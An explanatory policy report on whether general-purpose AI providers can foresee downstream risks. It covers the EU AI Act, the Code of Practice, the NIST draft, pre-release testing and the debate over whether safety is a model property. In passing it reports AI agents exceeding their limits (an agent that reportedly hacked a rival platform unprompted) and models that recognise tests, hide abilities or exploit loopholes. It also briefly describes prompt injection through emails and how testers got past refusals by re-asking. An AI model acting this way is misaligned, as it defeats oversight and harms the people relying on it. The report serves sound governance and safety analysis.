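# Can general-purpose AI providers assess risks from downstream uses they cannot foresee?

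## What does a provider know about how its model will be used?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The best-known kind is the large language model behind today's chatbots. The company that develops such a model and supplies it to others is its provider (American texts usually say "developer"). A provider may have thousands of business customers as well as the general public, and it did not plan most of what they do with the model. The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines these models by their breadth. Under *Article 3*, a general-purpose model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of other systems.

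A credit-scoring model, by contrast, has one job. It estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay, using a fixed set of facts such as income, debts and payment history. Its developer knows that the customers are lenders, the people affected are applicants, and a mistake means refusing a good borrower or accepting a bad one. The developer can run the model on old loans whose outcome is on record and count the errors, separately for men and women if needed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the AI Act, gives credit scoring as an example of a task that developers can easily specify and check against a standard set in advance. Credit scoring can still do harm, but before the first sale its developer can write a fairly complete list of what might go wrong.

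The provider of a general-purpose model cannot know in advance how it will be used, because customers finish the design. A customer can write standing instructions for the model to act as a tutor or sort insurance claims. It can change how the model responds by training it further on its own examples. It can also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system, turning it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. One customer may do all of this, and change the setup the next month, without telling the provider.

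### The chain from provider to user

Several parties usually stand between the provider and the effects of its model. A downstream provider builds a product or service on someone else's model. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses that product in its own work. The user types in the request and reads the answer. The people affected by the result, such as patients or job applicants, may never touch the system.

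The terms vary between texts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, while the AI Act's term is "downstream provider". One organisation can also be upstream in some relationships and downstream in others (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026), and a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both provider and downstream provider.

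The table draws mainly on Reed and colleagues and on Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article on how the law divides duties along the chain.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data, test results, known weaknesses; requests to the model, if it runs the model itself | The model, its built-in safeguards, the terms of use and, unless it publishes the model, who has access |
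| Downstream provider | The design of its own product, its customers' needs, whatever the provider discloses | Instructions, further training, connected tools, filters |
| Deployer | Its staff, its records, the people affected, results in daily work | Which decisions involve the system, who checks them, when to stop |
| User | The task in hand and the answer received | The request, and whether to rely on the answer |

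Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture. The provider knows the model's weak points but not how it will be used, and a deployer that knows its own use may never hear of those weak points. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers generally have more technical expertise and money than downstream companies, which better understand the setting where the model is used.

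How much a provider learns about actual use depends on how it supplies the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it receives every request and can study them as far as privacy and contracts allow. If it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), it sees nothing after the download. Even a provider that runs the model itself sees only part of how it is used. It may have a recruiter's question and the model's answer, but it does not learn whether the recruiter followed the advice or whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

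Reed and colleagues give reasons why companies often don't tell each other about risks. Some keep quiet about weaknesses for commercial reasons. A company may also have created a risk without noticing it. And some risks don't belong to any single component, because they appear only when one company's model is combined with another company's software.

When a company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, missing information about the model can cause problems for the builder, the employer and the applicant. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff on the design of a recruitment tool. The tool uses another company's general-purpose model, without further training, to extract facts from CVs, compare them with the job description, score the applicants and draw up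 a shortlist for a human recruiter. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the tool must show that the tool meets the law's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, but the model's provider holds some of the evidence and the builder may be unable to get it. The employer then struggles to oversee a tool that its supplier cannot fully explain, and the applicant is in an even worse position. The paper analyses a design rather than a tool in service, so it shows where information can go missing but not how often it does.

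### One vision model in a hospital and a shop

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies publicly acknowledge about AI risks, illustrates the difficulty with an example. A hospital uses a vision model, which interprets images, to diagnose skin cancer, and a retailer uses the same model to process returned goods. The model may be less accurate on darker skin, which would harm the hospital's patients, and fraudsters may learn how to fool it, which would cost the retailer money. The hospital and the retailer control how they use the model, but neither had any say in how its provider trained it.

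The provider knows what images went into training, and a careful provider might check whether the model does worse on dark skin in general. That check would not yield the rate at which the model misses tumours. Before using the model, a hospital can measure that rate by running it on past cases with a confirmed diagnosis and comparing groups of patients. Teichmann likewise argues that a hospital can validate a diagnostic tool on its own patients, while the model's maker cannot do this for every customer. However, a hospital with few dark-skinned patients may have too few cases for the difference to show. A downstream provider that pools results from many hospitals is then better placed than either the hospital or the model's provider.

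With the refund fraud, by contrast, the provider has the engineers to test whether altered pictures mislead the model, and would probably find that some do. But only the retailer knows how large a refund it approves without human review, or how people usually try to cheat it. The same weakness matters much less in the hospital, where hardly anyone gains by altering a photograph of their own mole. Accuracy on dark skin, meanwhile, is irrelevant to returned shoes. So the provider might discover both weaknesses and still be unable to state the risk. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and here both depend on the use.

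### Unforeseen uses, capabilities and consequences

The claim that providers "cannot foresee" downstream risks can mean three things, and they call for different remedies.

A provider may fail to foresee a use. For example, the people who built a vision model may not have thought that someone would use it on returned goods. The provider can partly reduce this ignorance by asking customers what they are doing or, if it runs the model itself, by checking how they use it. A provider may also foresee a type of use without knowing of each case. It may not know about a particular recruitment tool, but it should expect that someone has built one.

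A provider can know how its model will be used and still not foresee what the model will be able to do. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its own model, Claude, run a small vending machine business in its office for a month. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic had built the model and chosen the task, but it was still hard to predict where Claude would succeed and where it would fail. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Newer models are far more capable, so these particular mistakes matter less than the unevenness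 of the models' abilities, which researchers call "jaggedness". A model can also have unwelcome abilities that its provider didn't expect. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

Finally, an expected use of a working model can have unforeseen consequences. Reed and colleagues warn that if many financial firms deploy agents based on similar models and overlapping training data, the agents may settle on the same strategy without any contact between the firms, and that their acting on it together could destabilize a market. Each firm could test its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong. This is a forecast, though the British Parliament's Treasury Committee has taken the wider danger seriously enough to recommend AI-specific stress tests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes slower harms,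 which build up as a person's relationship with an AI assistant deepens and become visible only when someone monitors many users together. If that is right, the company that runs the assistant may be the only party able to notice them. Better tests before release would do little about harms of this kind, though they would help with surprising capabilities.

### What "reasonably foreseeable" means

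In law, a risk is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the same position could have expected it. A company must therefore anticipate obvious dangers even if it never actually thought of them, but it need not anticipate everything that someone could imagine. For example, a ladder maker should expect people to stand on the top rung despite the warning label, but it need not plan for a customer using the ladder as a raft.

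The EU AI Act applies the idea to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition works well for a credit-scoring product, whose provider states the purpose in its instructions and sales material, but a general-purpose model barely has a single purpose to depart from. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a disclaimer listing forbidden uses is not enough to keep a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, out of the high-risk class if the provider's own materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

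Much then depends on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, Abungu (2026) imagines an agent that schedules operations for a hospital and wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The harm was easy to foresee if it is described as "a malfunctioning scheduling agent may injure a patient", but impossible to foresee if it is described as the exact chain of computations that put this patient below that one. The developer's lawyers will prefer the second description. Abungu wants courts to ask whether the broad category of harm was foreseeable, at least for physical and mental injuries from autonomous agents. Abungu's reason is that developers chose to build systems that are powerful and hard to interpret, and should not benefit in court from the resulting unpredictability.

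If the category of harm is broad enough, everything becomes foreseeable and foreseeability no longer limits liability. To avoid this, Abungu would relax the test only when a court decides whether the developer owed a duty of care. Whether the developer was careless, and whether the harm is too remote from the carelessness, would still depend on the details. That seems reasonable for a hospital scheduler, whose purpose is plain. It helps less with a general-purpose model, whose provider can foresee that it may injure someone somehow but cannot tell from that what to test.

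### The two tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. The first applies to all providers and consists mostly of documentation. *Article 53* requires them to document how they trained and tested the model, give downstream providers enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two of these requirements unless their models carry systemic risk.

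The second tier covers models with systemic risk, which means large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The main test is whether the computation used to train a model exceeds a threshold. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show that they comply.

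A provider in the first tier has to inform others but need not assess what they will do with the information. Reed and colleagues note that this information is bound to be general: a developer must document known biases in its training data, but probably cannot predict how a bank's use of the model in Frankfurt creates different risks from the same use in London. A provider in the second tier must assess risks, but only those of systemic scale. A flaw that spoils one employer's shortlist is unlikely to qualify, and the job of assessing it falls to the company that built the hiring tool.

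### Knowing of a risk and answering for it

Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says that downstream companies should handle the risks for which they have the information, the capability or the opportunity to act. For those companies, this comes close to making whoever can see a risk responsible for it. The law often separates responsibility for a risk from the ability to see it. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts with government backing, set out how it expects English courts to treat harm from AI. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the taskforce's view that a public hospital trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would pay and then try to recover money from the tool's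 developer. The developer of an underlying general-purpose model, however, is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that it could not foresee.

Ability to foresee the harm is only one of the grounds for responsibility that Teichmann lists. The others are control over the system, benefit from the product and capability to prevent the damage, which have little to do with knowledge. A provider that earns money from every use has a reason to bear some of the cost of harm even where it could not have known about it. In the survey that Saeri and colleagues draw on, 272 specialists in AI risk placed the most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, although none of these groups sees the daily work of a hospital or a shop.

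Tying responsibility to knowledge also rewards a company for not looking. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes a duty to make reasonable efforts to find out, so a developer that could have known of a harm but didn't has already failed in that duty. A system designed to protect users' privacy may legitimately keep the developer from knowing about some harms, but one designed to prevent the developer from learning what it ought to know evades the duty. The difference lies in the developer's reasons, which a court would find hard to establish because any company can cite privacy as a legitimate reason.

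## How can a provider assess risks before the uses are known, and how well does it work?

A provider that cannot list the uses of its model can still test what the model can do. The ability to find security holes in software, for example, matters whether the customer is a bank's security team or a blackmailer. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, based a proposal for regulation on this idea. They argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments should require developers of the most capable models to assess them before release, because rules for particular sectors, such as policing, would miss some of the worst dangers.

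They argue in part that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A language model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly (researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are). Nobody can test a model on every task it might be good at, and users discover abilities that the developer missed. For example, users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

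Released models are also hard to make safe. People reword forbidden requests until a model complies, or hide instructions in an email that can make an AI assistant send out its owner's private data. Models can also spread to criminals, who are not bound by rules for hospitals and police forces. When Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model in 2023, people posted them on public websites within a week, against Meta's terms.

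The proposal concerns only severe risks to public safety, and even there Anderljung and colleagues concede that the harmfulness of what a model does "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". Their example is copywriting, which is useful to a company but harmful when a propagandist uses it. A test of persuasive writing would give the same score in both cases. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) accepts the case for regulation but cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection that harmfulness is not merely a property of the model. Testing a model's abilities can therefore show what it makes possible, but the provider needs other evidence to judge how likely anyone is to do it.

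### The procedure in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the July 2025 Code of Practice, combines the two kinds of evidence. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs must complete the whole procedure at least before releasing a model, and again if something undermines the procedure's conclusions.

The provider begins by identifying risks. It draws up its own list, considering matters such as public health, privacy and discrimination, and keeps those risks that it finds to be systemic. Every signatory must also assess four risks, a selection that digital-rights groups disputed:

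- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model helps to bring about;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, where the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

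To assess the risk of cyber offence, for example, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. In one scenario, a small gang with little technical skill might use the model to find an unknown flaw in water companies' software, write a program that exploits it, and attack dozens of companies in one night. The provider decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, as long as they are appropriate to the risk.

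It then gathers information that does not depend on the model. For the gang, this could include records of past attacks, interviews with security experts, and a survey of what rival models can already do.

Evaluators then test the model. They might have it attack a simulated company network, or measure whether novices get further with the model than without it. They must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would, which can mean giving it tools, more computing time or further training. Some testing must be open-ended so that evaluators can look for abilities and behaviour they did not expect. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the provider has looked for qualified ones and found none, or the model is no riskier than one already found safe.

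The provider uses all this to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It may give a range of percentages and euros, but the Code also allows a single word such as "moderate".

The provider compares the test results with risk tiers, which are measurable levels it has defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyber offence, a model might reach a lower tier if it can help a trained attacker work faster, and a higher one if it can break into a well-defended network without human help. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider also has to leave a safety margin, because the evaluators may have missed some of the model's abilities, later improvements may add new ones, and users may defeat the safeguards. If the tests put the model just short of the higher tier, a cautious provider would treat it as having reached that tier.

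The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that several companies reasoned similarly about biological weapons in 2025. They released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

If the provider judges the risks acceptable, it may release the model. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and then assess it again. After release it monitors how the model is used, for instance by looking for signs of it in known malware and on public forums. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must report this to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

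The provider makes most of the important judgements itself. It writes the scenarios, sets the risk tiers and chooses the safety margin, so two careful companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office receives the provider's reasons and can question them.

### Which unforeseen uses the procedure can catch

A provider that follows these steps doesn't need to have thought of water companies. If the tests show that the model can exploit unknown flaws in common software, the finding also applies to hospitals and game studios, and a safeguard that stops the model from writing attack programs protects them all. Open-ended testing may turn up an ability nobody had asked about. Monitoring may reveal unpredicted uses, though only after they have begun.

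The procedure works less well when the danger comes from something another company adds to the model. Evaluators are supposed to test the model with the kind of software and tools it will have in use. They choose these based on the integrations planned for the model and those already in use with similar models, if the provider knows of them. Similarly, a signatory must describe how AI systems incorporate its model in the records it keeps for the AI Office, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

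If a security firm connects the model to its private collection of undisclosed software flaws, an intruder who takes over the firm's account has a far more dangerous tool than the one the provider tested. These two clauses don't require the provider to find out about the connection. But the provider must explain its assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model, which at least lets the AI Office see what the tests left out. If the provider later learns of a material change in use, it must update its report.

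### NIST's draft guidance

The United States has a voluntary counterpart that covers the rest of the supply chain more fully. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. NIST revised it after comments from more than 70 experts and published the second draft in January 2025. The draft covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, not accidents.

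Under the draft, a developer should start before it trains the model, by studying similar models already in use and forecasting what the new one will be able to do. For each danger, it then describes who the attacker is, what chain of tasks the attacker must complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and what harm would result. The chain matters because a model may help with only part of it. An attacker who wants to cut off a city's water has to find a security flaw, exploit it, move through the water company's network and work out how to disrupt the pumps. Even with a model that is excellent at finding flaws, the attacker may be unable to disrupt the pumps.

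The draft also directs developers to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a free program finds the same flaws just as quickly, the new model adds little risk. This prevents a developer from treating every alarming answer as a new danger. But the baseline changes with every release, so ten models in a row could each add only a little risk over the one before and together make the tenth much more dangerous than anything available before the first.

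The institute focuses on developers because they know most about a model's design and basic abilities, and can reduce risks before anyone else uses it. Companies that adapt or deploy the model should start from the developer's information and manage the misuse risks specific to their own use. Cloud companies help protect the model from theft, while hosting sites and app stores set terms of service and watch for breaches. Members of the public can report misuse. All this depends on companies telling each other about risks. Commercial secrecy, one of the reasons Reed and colleagues give for their silence, applies here too.

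The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the institute's first draft of the guidance in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It asked the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. It also wanted a way to report misuse after release. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital-rights group, welcomed the second draft's clearer statement of its limits but pointed out that the guidance does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, so a provider could follow all of it without learning whether its model treats job applicants fairly.

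The guidance soon lost part of its legal basis. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had directed the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, to develop guidelines for testing such models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the same month the second draft came out. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news article updated in March 2026, still describes the guidance as a draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

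The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have an agreed standard.

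### What tests before release miss

Both procedures rely heavily on tests, and a good result before release does not guarantee safe use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and what happens in the real world. They also report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes to score well. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed differences between behaviour in testing and in use among long-term concerns. If a model hides an ability whenever it recognises a test, the provider may release it believing the ability is absent. The Code requires evaluators to minimise such deception, but they cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded.

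Even an accurate result may hold only for the set-up that the evaluators used. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how a model's measured safety depends on the test format, such as whether the model answers multiple-choice questions or writes freely, and whether it works alone or inside the software that turns it into an agent. Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. For a model that responds safely 95 times out of 100, a drop of 10 points triples the number of failures. Some models were far more sensitive to format than others, and the result in one format did not predict the size of the difference, so a provider cannot subtract a standard amount to correct for the format.

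*Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends testing models in the full range of set-ups that developers and downstream companies intend to use. A provider can do this for its own products and for common types of agent, but it cannot reproduce a set-up that a customer has not yet invented.

Tests can also overstate a danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that cheap early tests may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests do not confirm. Realistic tests are sometimes impossible, because it would be unethical to harm people or build a weapon to see whether a model helps. A developer may also lack the expertise, time or equipment of the attackers it is trying to imitate.

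*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that a test at one moment cannot detect harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill. It also cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025, and it calls such attacks invisible to pre-release testing. That claim is too strong, because Anderljung and colleagues described this type of attack in 2023, and a provider can test how well its model resists it. The provider could not know which organisations would connect the model to sensitive data, or what new tricks the attackers would find.

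Monitoring after release could reveal some of this, but *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor their AI systems for accuracy, drift (changes in performance over time) and misuse. A provider that relies on its customers to notice problems will therefore often not learn of them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in August, covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, so this part of the report is not about what customers choose to do with a model. Anthropic also considered catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in outside use than in its own use of the models.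 A review of this part is still a useful check on the method, because a company should know more about its own use of a model than about anyone else's.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

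The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during its review of their text. For a second review, METR had much more information, including extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But even with inside information, it was unsure whether the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had.

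METR judged Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. A more direct test of risk assessment would compare what providers predicted with the harm that followed. The NIST draft recommends that developers record such comparisons for similar earlier models, "when and if relevant and accessible". Under the Code, signatories should consider the past accuracy of similar assessments when they set their safety margins.

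Checking a provider's predictions against what happens requires good records of harm, which are scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. The predictions also have to be precise enough to be proved wrong, and hardly any outcome would disprove a rating of "moderate" risk. If a provider predicts a serious danger, adds safeguards and sees no disaster, the safeguards may have worked or the provider may have overestimated the danger.

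A few years without a rare catastrophe would not show whether a provider had assessed its risk accurately. Forecasts of fraud are easier to test because fraud is common. A provider could publish a forecast of how often people will try to use a new model for scams, then count the attempts it detects on its own servers. The count would still miss attempts the provider fails to recognise and any made with downloaded copies of the model.

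## Which risks can be judged only where the model is used?

To count scams, a provider must first recognise them, and a scam email can look like any other email. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this difficulty in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A fraudster might ask a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is hours away and that the details are behind a link. An honest manager might send the same message. The email is fraudulent because the web page behind the link steals the employee's password, and the fraudster never shows the model that page. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

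The fraudster doesn't have to trick the model into breaking a rule, so better safeguards against trickery would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same is true of propaganda and bioterrorism. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, and most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology. The provider already knows that its model can write good emails and explain laboratory methods, so it learns nothing new by testing for those abilities.

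"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" makes four recommendations. First, defences against misuse should sit mainly where attackers use the model's output. An email service, for example, can check the links in a message against a list of dangerous addresses, whoever wrote the message. Second, anyone assessing a model should estimate its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing tools already allow. NIST's draft also uses this measure. Third, red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, should find out what it newly enables attackers to do, so that defenders have time to prepare. Testing whether anyone can misuse the model is less useful, because someone always can. Fourth, outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that builds the best hacking system it can on its own model may discover a danger it can't prevent, which gives it a reason not to look.

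Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. Their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to bias and accidents. For bad legal or medical advice, they think it makes sense to study the model itself. They first listed fake intimate images as an exception too, but withdrew it because a model can't detect whether the person shown has consented. Even so, they consider refusing all nude images an acceptable tradeoff, unlike refusing all emails.

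The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) takes a position close to that concession in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepts a number of their points but objects to blanket statements. Some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, and working out which takes care. A provider has to compare the harm that a refusal prevents with the legitimate work it blocks. Refusing to produce nude images inconveniences few customers, whereas a model that refused to write emails would be useless in an office. To make that comparison, the provider needs to know something about how people use the model.

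A provider can obtain some of the context that the model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users, for instance by checking their identity or employer. A vaccine laboratory might then get an answer about a dangerous virus that an anonymous account would not. Identity checks would do less to prevent phishing, because a verified office worker can still write a fraudulent email. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about reviewing an account's past requests, since hundreds of requests reveal more than a single request does. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

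Defending against misuse puts a burden on everyone else. For example, people can no longer trust a photograph just because it looks real. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should morally bear some of this burden because they profit from the good uses, though they see no legal tool to enforce this.

### Finding software flaws in 2024 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor also took part in a larger study of marginal risk, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024). The researchers assessed how much open-weight models added to the danger that attackers would find software flaws automatically. They judged the added risk low because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded in using an open model this way, tools for finding flaws had existed for years, and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake intimate images, where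 people had already used open models to do clear harm.

They also said the low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to a limited number of companies. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes how the model found flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands of developers had missed, and turned them into working attacks without expert guidance. A month later, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had found GPT-5.5 comparable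 to Mythos. GPT-5.5 was already on general release.

Neither model is open-weight, but open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (summer 2026) reports tests of open-weight models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. The best of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, got less far on the network attack, but each attempt cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed models. It occasionally refused a short task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking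 again.

These results don't show that open models can do what Mythos did. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jump. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, tested three leading commercial models and two open ones on two of the flaws that Anthropic had described. None of the five found them without extremely revealing hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that a study by AISLE, another security company, tested only whether models could reason about an attack, not whether they could build one. Some people had cited that study as proof that cheap models could match Mythos.

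The software around a model matters too. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that a range of AI security tools rivalled the newest models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used software library.

The low rating was reasonable in 2024, but the assumptions behind it are now weaker. Defenders got Mythos first, but judging by AISI's figures, such a lead may last only months. Defenders can also lose access. Axios reported that the Trump administration shut down a later model, Mythos 5, before letting Anthropic release it again to a limited group of approved organisations. The added risk from open models has probably grown, but AISI's tests don't show by how much, because they measure ability in a simulation, not how many more real attacks succeed.

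Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, without knowing what any particular customer planned. That fits O'Keefe's view that some safety decisions should be made at the model level. But the danger to a bank or an airline depends on which of its old systems it has repaired, and the company itself is best placed to find that out. Schneier and Raghavan expect that some companies will make repairs too slowly and that a few years of constant hacks may follow.

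### Rules for uses and rules for models

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also doubt that anyone can judge most risks from the model alone. They point out that regulators developed many of their tools for single-task AI. A test of a credit-scoring model has a clear target (repayment) and a limited scope (loan applications), and other evaluators can reproduce it with the same records.

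A general-purpose model has none of the three advantages. Its developer trained it to predict missing words, so there is no single outcome to measure it against. Evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that are often very unlike what people do with the model. They can't cover the full range of requests. Two evaluators who set the model up differently may also get quite different results for what seems to be the same job.

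The criticism is strongest for accuracy and fairness. It is weaker for cyber offence, where evaluators have a clear target, such as breaking into a simulated network.

Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate the uses of AI and their consequences. A model that writes children's stories may produce unsuitable material, a legal drafting tool may invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and a coding assistant may introduce security holes. These products may have nothing in common except the size of their models or the amount of computation used to train them, and both are poor guides to these dangers. A compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train and cover a harmless climate model that took a lot.

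Companies can also get around rules that rely on technical definitions. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers switched to using radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. Similarly, an AI developer could stay under a compute threshold while improving its model in ways the threshold doesn't count.

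They would still accept rules on the model itself as a last resort, under three conditions:

- rules about uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the rule does more good than harm.

Nuclear safety is their example of the first condition, since punishing the operator after a meltdown would be too late. They think AI that helps people make biological weapons may raise similar concerns. Even there, they would look beyond the model, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for biological materials and license laboratories.

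The second condition is hard to apply to catastrophes. Wang and colleagues want evidence that the harm is plausible, but they note that catastrophes have little or no history from which to calculate a probability. Before the first disaster, a regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and would probably rely on the tests of general abilities that Wang and colleagues distrust.

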